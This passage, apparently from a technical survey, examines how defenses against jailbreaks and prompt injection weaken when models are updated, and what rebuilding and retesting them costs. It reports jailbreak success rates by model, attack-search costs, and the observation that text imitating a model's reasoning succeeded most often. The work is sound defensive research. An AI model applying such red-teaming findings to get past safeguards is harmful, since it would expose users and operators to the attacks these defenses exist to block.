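Newer versions were not always harder to attack. Most of the shared jailbreaks had failed on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which also resisted new searches better than its predecessor. The January 2024 version lost most of that gain. GPT-4o became more resistant with each update, but its first version refused only 10.6% of requests under PAIR, compared with 63.4% for the GPT-4 version released a month earlier.

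People, too, kept finding new attacks. In the 2026 competition, successes on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. One attempt in 12 succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with about one in 200 on Claude Opus 4.5. Some general strategies also outlasted the models they first worked on. For example, text that imitates a model's own reasoning was a common approach in the 2025 contest and had the highest success rate of any strategy in the 2026 one.

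Further safety training can make new searches for attacks less successful, but it sometimes weakens the model's other abilities. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on about 20,000 safety examples. Its refusal rate rose from 15.6% to 90.6% against the search method TAP, and from 13.7% to 43.8% against another, GPTFuzz. Its scores fell on three of five language tasks. On the test of classifying reviews as positive or negative, its score fell from 83.8% to 52.2%.

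## What it costs to keep a defensive input working

A developer may see no change when a defensive input stops working, whereas an attacker whose string fails finds out at once because the model refuses. After each change of model, the developer has to find out whether the input has weakened. If it has, the developer has to run a new search, test the result against attacks, and check that it hasn't made the model worse at ordinary work.

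### Why a weakened defense is hard to notice

A defensive input can stop working without anyone noticing. DefensiveTokens, for example, are learned vectors that protect a model against prompt injection. When a developer leaves them out, the model runs exactly as it would with no defense. Chen and colleagues count this as an advantage, because answers stay as good as before. But answers could also stay just as good after an update has made the vectors useless. The failure then shows only when somebody plants an instruction, and an attacker may hide the result from the user. A weakened task prompt is easier to notice because it produces wrong answers, which users tend to complain about.

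Average accuracy can also hide how much an update weakens a defense. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) tested four hand-written prompts for detecting toxic comments, a simple kind of defense, on five versions of GPT-3.5. They treated each pair of versions as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of cases, and 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. On a set of GitHub discussions, 90% of these new errors let toxic text through, although only 42.5% of the discussions were toxic.

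Accuracy is an especially poor measure of a filter when attacks are rare. In the study's other set, 959 of 1,000 comments were harmless, so a filter that never flagged anything would have scored 95.9%, higher than any prompt scored on any version. The model's confidence was also little help in spotting the new errors. In 63.8% of them, the model gave the same answer all 20 times the researchers asked the question.

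Regression tests catch behavior that worked before a software change and fails after it. Ma and colleagues recommend running them on groups of related cases, since single answers change too often and an overall average hides too much. *CASPER* (2026) describes a way to automate this. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests to rerun whenever the model version or prompt template changes, including checks for weakened refusals. Tests of a defensive input have to include attacks, because a model can handle ordinary requests correctly with or without the defense.

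The judge that scores these tests can also make a loss look smaller. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Three people assessed 146 answers by hand to find out how often automatic judges were wrong. On the company's own test set, the best judge accepted 90.5% of correct answers but also 37.5% of wrong ones. If a judge accepts a share $t$ of correct answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, and a share $c$ of all answers is correct, the share it accepts is

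$$o = tc + f(1-c)$$

When the real value $c$ falls, the observed value $o$ falls by only $t-f$ times as much. Here $t-f$ is 0.53, so a real drop of 10 points would look like a drop of 5.3. Casey and colleagues corrected for this with a statistical method that also accounted for their small samples. Tests of defenses need the same correction if a judge model decides which attacks succeeded.

### What a new search costs

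Researchers measure the effort of a search in different units, such as processor hours or number of requests. Many of them used the A100, a data-center processor that Nvidia introduced in 2020. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports an average of 12 hours on one A100 to find a string that makes a model write a forbidden word. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports about two hours to find a jailbreak string for a single request. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025), by Davari, Garg and colleagues, counts the requests it took to adapt readable prompts from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o on five reasoning tasks.

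| Input | Cost of one search | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive suffix | 500 steps on one A100 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Suffix aimed at a 4-bit model | 500 steps, 3 hours on four A100s | Agnihotri and colleagues |
| Five defensive vectors | 1 hour on four A100s | Chen and colleagues |
| Steering image, one model | about 2,000 steps | Balakrishnan and Phute |
| Steering image, two models | 5,000 to 10,000 steps | Balakrishnan and Phute |
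| Jailbreak image, one model or eight | under 500 steps | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Readable prompt | about 2,800 to 10,100 requests | Davari and colleagues |

The step counts can't be compared across kinds of input. A step in a suffix search tests hundreds of candidate strings, while a step in an image search adjusts one picture. A step on eight models also takes about eight times as much computation as a step on one.

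Sharing a steering image between two models did not save any computing. Two separate images would take about 4,000 steps in total, each run on one model. The shared image took 5,000 to 10,000 steps, each run on both models, which is 2.5 to 5 times the work if a step takes the same computing on either model. The shared sycophancy image was still improving after 20,000 steps. These figures exclude the search for the best layers, strengths and token positions for the steering vectors, which Balakrishnan and Phute had to do separately for each model and behavior.

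Defensive vectors are small, but training them takes about as much computing as training the defense into the weights, because the gradient has to pass through the whole model either way. The method is easy to reuse. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* uses it for a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model, with 20 vectors and 25,000 training examples, compared with the five vectors and about 51,000 examples that Chen and colleagues used.

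### Starting from the old input

A developer could try to shorten the search for a new input by starting from the old one. The best evidence for this approach comes from *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, in which researchers translated soft prompts from RoBERTa to the much larger T5 and then continued training them. On tasks similar to those used to build the translation, some prompts matched a newly trained one in a thirtieth of the time. But training them until they stopped improving was at most twice as fast as training new ones, and slower on some tasks. Building the translation also required task data and training on the new model.

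Starting from an old readable prompt can stop being an advantage after further optimization. Davari and colleagues found that prompts tuned on GPT-3.5 scored 1 to 3.4 points higher on GPT-4o than default prompts. After 15 rounds of further search, however, runs that started from the old prompts scored lower than runs that started from the default prompts on four of the five tasks, and two of those differences were statistically significant. On one task, the search lowered the old prompt's score from 95.8% to 92.3%. The researchers attribute this to a search that learns only from errors, since it can delete instructions that were working.

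The paper's own method also records which parts of the prompt seem to lead to correct answers, and tells the search to keep them. It ended 2.6 to 12.2 points higher than the ordinary search and used 4% to 6% fewer requests. Every run started from the old prompt, so the results show that the method is better at preserving a good starting prompt, but not how much starting from that prompt helped. A developer should at least keep the unchanged old prompt among the candidates.

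Without further training, a soft prompt may help little on the next version of a model. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes soft prompts that help a vision-language model find objects in specialized pictures, such as aerial photographs. They brought Qwen3-VL-8B to 14.7 out of 100. The newer Qwen3.5-9B averaged 9.9 without them and 10.7 with them, which closes about 17% of the gap between 9.9 and 14.7. The old prompts helped the newer model on 13 of the 20 sets of pictures and hurt it on the other seven.

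### Checking the new input

Checking a defense properly can cost more than building it. Replaying old attacks is cheap, but a defense that stops them may still fail against attacks optimized with it in place. Chen and colleagues' smaller test has 208 cases. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) puts each step of a GCG attack on a defended model at about three seconds on an A100. At 500 steps per case, attacking all 208 cases would take

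$$\frac{208\times 500\times 3}{3600}\approx 87\ \text{hours}$$

That is more than 20 times the four A100-hours needed to train the vectors.

The developer also has to check for side effects, which can look like improvements. When Casey and colleagues used an automatic optimizer to adapt Verint's prompt to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, accuracy on the company's own test set rose by an estimated 8 points. But the model also declined to answer 7.5% of the questions, up from 2.1%, and its accuracy on a public test set did not improve. A defensive prompt can likewise score well by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. Soft prompts also need several training runs, because results vary by chance. In the object-finding study, scores differed by 20% to 28% between runs with different random seeds.

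### What developers tell their customers

OpenAI and Anthropic both advise customers to revise old prompts when they change models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Prompt Migration and Improvement Using the New Optimizer* (August 2025) introduced a tool for adapting prompts to GPT-5. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI went further, warning customers not to simply swap it in for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 and advising them to retune their prompts as they would for a different family of models (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, April 2026). According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, old prompts often spell out too many steps because earlier models needed more help, and these extra instructions can make the new model's answers mechanical.

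Anthropic maintains a separate guide for each of its current model lines. Its *migration guide* recommends deleting instructions to double-check work from prompts for Claude Opus 5, because the model already does this and the old instructions make it check too much. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, the model still performs well on prompts written for Opus 4.8, although some behaviors, such as answer length, often need tuning.

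OpenAI has automated some of this work with a command that has its coding agent, Codex, apply the recommended changes to a customer's software. *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* tells the agent to report a problem that goes beyond the model name and the prompts rather than improvise a larger upgrade.

This advice puts defensive text at risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* summarizes the recommended procedure as starting with the smallest prompt that does the job, then tuning it on representative examples. A sentence that protects against injection doesn't help with ordinary requests. If the examples contain no attacks, a developer or coding agent following the procedure will probably leave that sentence out.

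Reports from companies differ on how much rewriting helps. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes Tursio, an enterprise search product whose prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The failures included invented column names and output that the software could not read. Rewritten prompts passed every test on GPT-4.1, but the developers had used the failed tests to guide the rewriting. They then built a broader set of 110 questions for future model changes. At Verint, the old prompt worked well on the new models, and neither manual nor automatic rewriting produced a clearly better one.

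An attacker can search for the cases in which a defense fails, so a 2% failure rate matters more for a defense than for an ordinary product, where it may be a minor nuisance.

### A budget for one year

Suppose a company maintains defensive vectors for three behaviors on four open-weight models, and each model changes four times a year. That makes 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 rebuilds a year. The table is an illustration based on the costs of training and attack steps in the studies above. All other figures are assumptions, including three training runs per rebuild and new attacks on 100 test cases.

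| Work for one rebuild | A100-hours | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the loss | 1 | 1 |
| Training new vectors | 12 | 4 |
| Attacking the new defense | 42 | 8 |
| Checking for side effects | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 60 | 21 |

Over a year this comes to 2,880 A100-hours and 1,008 staff hours. At an assumed $3 per A100-hour and $100 per staff hour, the company spends about $8,600 on computing and $101,000 on staff. Computing for all the training runs costs about $1,700, less than 2% of total spending, so automating the tests could save this company much more than a faster search would. Larger models would raise the share that goes to computing.

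The budget depends most on the number of rebuilds. Verint has to replace a model about once a year, but each replacement affects every product built on that model, and the company sells more than a dozen products that use language models. Companies that follow each new release would rebuild far more often, since releases are now often only weeks apart.

### Attackers and defenders compared

Small chances add up for an attacker, while small losses add up against a defender. If an attack has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent tries give a 64% chance of at least one success. If a defense keeps 85% of its effect at each of four updates, it ends the year with 52%:

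$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64 \qquad\qquad 0.85^4\approx 0.52$$

On Llama 3.1, fresh DefensiveTokens vectors cut the success rate of simple injections from 26.6% to 0.19%. If only 52% of that effect remained, the rate would be about 12.8%. An attacker with 20 independent tries would then have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 4% against the fresh vectors.

Both calculations assume that tries are independent, which is often wrong. Twenty similar strings may all rely on the same weakness. In the extreme case, 5% of systems have that weakness and the rest are immune, so 20 tries do no better than one. But an attacker who learns from failures can succeed more than 64% of the time. The provider may also notice the failed tries and block the account, which the 64% figure doesn't account for.

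The defender's calculation assumes that each update removes the same share of the defense's remaining effectiveness. Losses may instead slow down, as they did for the ProFLingo fingerprints during fine-tuning, or one update may do nearly all the damage. If three updates leave a defense untouched and the fourth leaves only 40% of its effectiveness, average retention is still 85%, but the defense ends at 40%. When retention averages 85% over four updates, the defense can end at 52% at most, because numbers with a fixed average have their largest product when they are all equal.

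The defender has some advantages. Providers announce retirements in advance, so a customer can test the replacement before switching. A provider also has full access to its own model, and rebuilding a defense once protects every user. The attacker's main advantage is that they lose little from a failed attempt, while a single failure of the defense can be serious.

### Ways to reduce the cost

Pinning the model avoids the work for as long as the snapshot lasts, often more than a year. The old defense works as well as before, but so do known attacks on that model. Notice of a shutdown can also be short: OpenAI gave Tursio's developers a year to leave GPT-4-32k, but only three months to leave GPT-4.5-preview. A model's behavior may also change while its name stays the same. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write the same database function on two consecutive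 days. The first version passed every test, and the second failed a test for safe encoding. The researchers suspect an unannounced change in the provider's systems, though random variation could also explain a single failure.

Optimizing on several models at once, called an ensemble, could produce an input that keeps working after the next update. This worked for Schaeffer and colleagues' attack images, but only when the models in the ensemble were very similar to the target. A provider with many checkpoints of its own model could try the same with a defensive image. Steering images made on two dissimilar models had little effect on other models. Even with an ensemble, the provider would still have to test the input on each model separately.

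Readable prompts need no access to the weights, and people can inspect and edit them. They often keep working when the model changes, as Verint's did, and in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* even heavily shortened prompts usually transferred to other models. But the prompts in *Surrogate Fidelity* lowered accuracy slightly on average when moved, and the AEGIS detection prompt lost much of its benefit on smaller models. Readable defenses may also be weaker from the start, since the ones Chen and colleagues tested stopped far fewer injections than learned vectors did. Rewriting a soft prompt in words doesn't solve the problem of moving it to a new model. In the object-finding study, the old vectors outperformed their written version on the newer model for 18 of the 20 sets of pictures.

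Training the behavior into the weights removes the separate input, so nobody can forget to add it. This protected Chen and colleagues' models about as well as the vectors did and took about as much computing. But the developer has to repeat the training for each new model, and a customer's later fine-tuning can weaken the behavior. Changing the weights can also damage other abilities, whereas removing a soft prompt restores the original model completely. In the object-finding study, the weight changes that matched the soft prompts' accuracy lowered the model's score on general questions about pictures by 35%, and the largest changes lowered it by 56%.

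While in place, a soft prompt can make a model worse at a task it could already do. The same researchers trained a robot's control model to open drawers, which it could already do in 30.0% of trials. A soft prompt lowered the success rate to 21.7%, or raised it to 45.0% if they stopped training early. Changing the weights raised it to between 66.7% and 78.3%. On two tasks that the robot could barely do, soft prompts worked about as well as weight changes. Chat models already refuse many harmful requests, so a developer who adds a soft prompt to strengthen refusal should check that the model still refuses the harmful requests it refused before.

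The choice also depends on who is making it. A provider already puts each new release through safety training, so adding a defense at that stage may take little extra work. A customer of a closed service can usually only pin a model snapshot or use readable prompts, and pinning only postpones retesting until the provider retires the snapshot.
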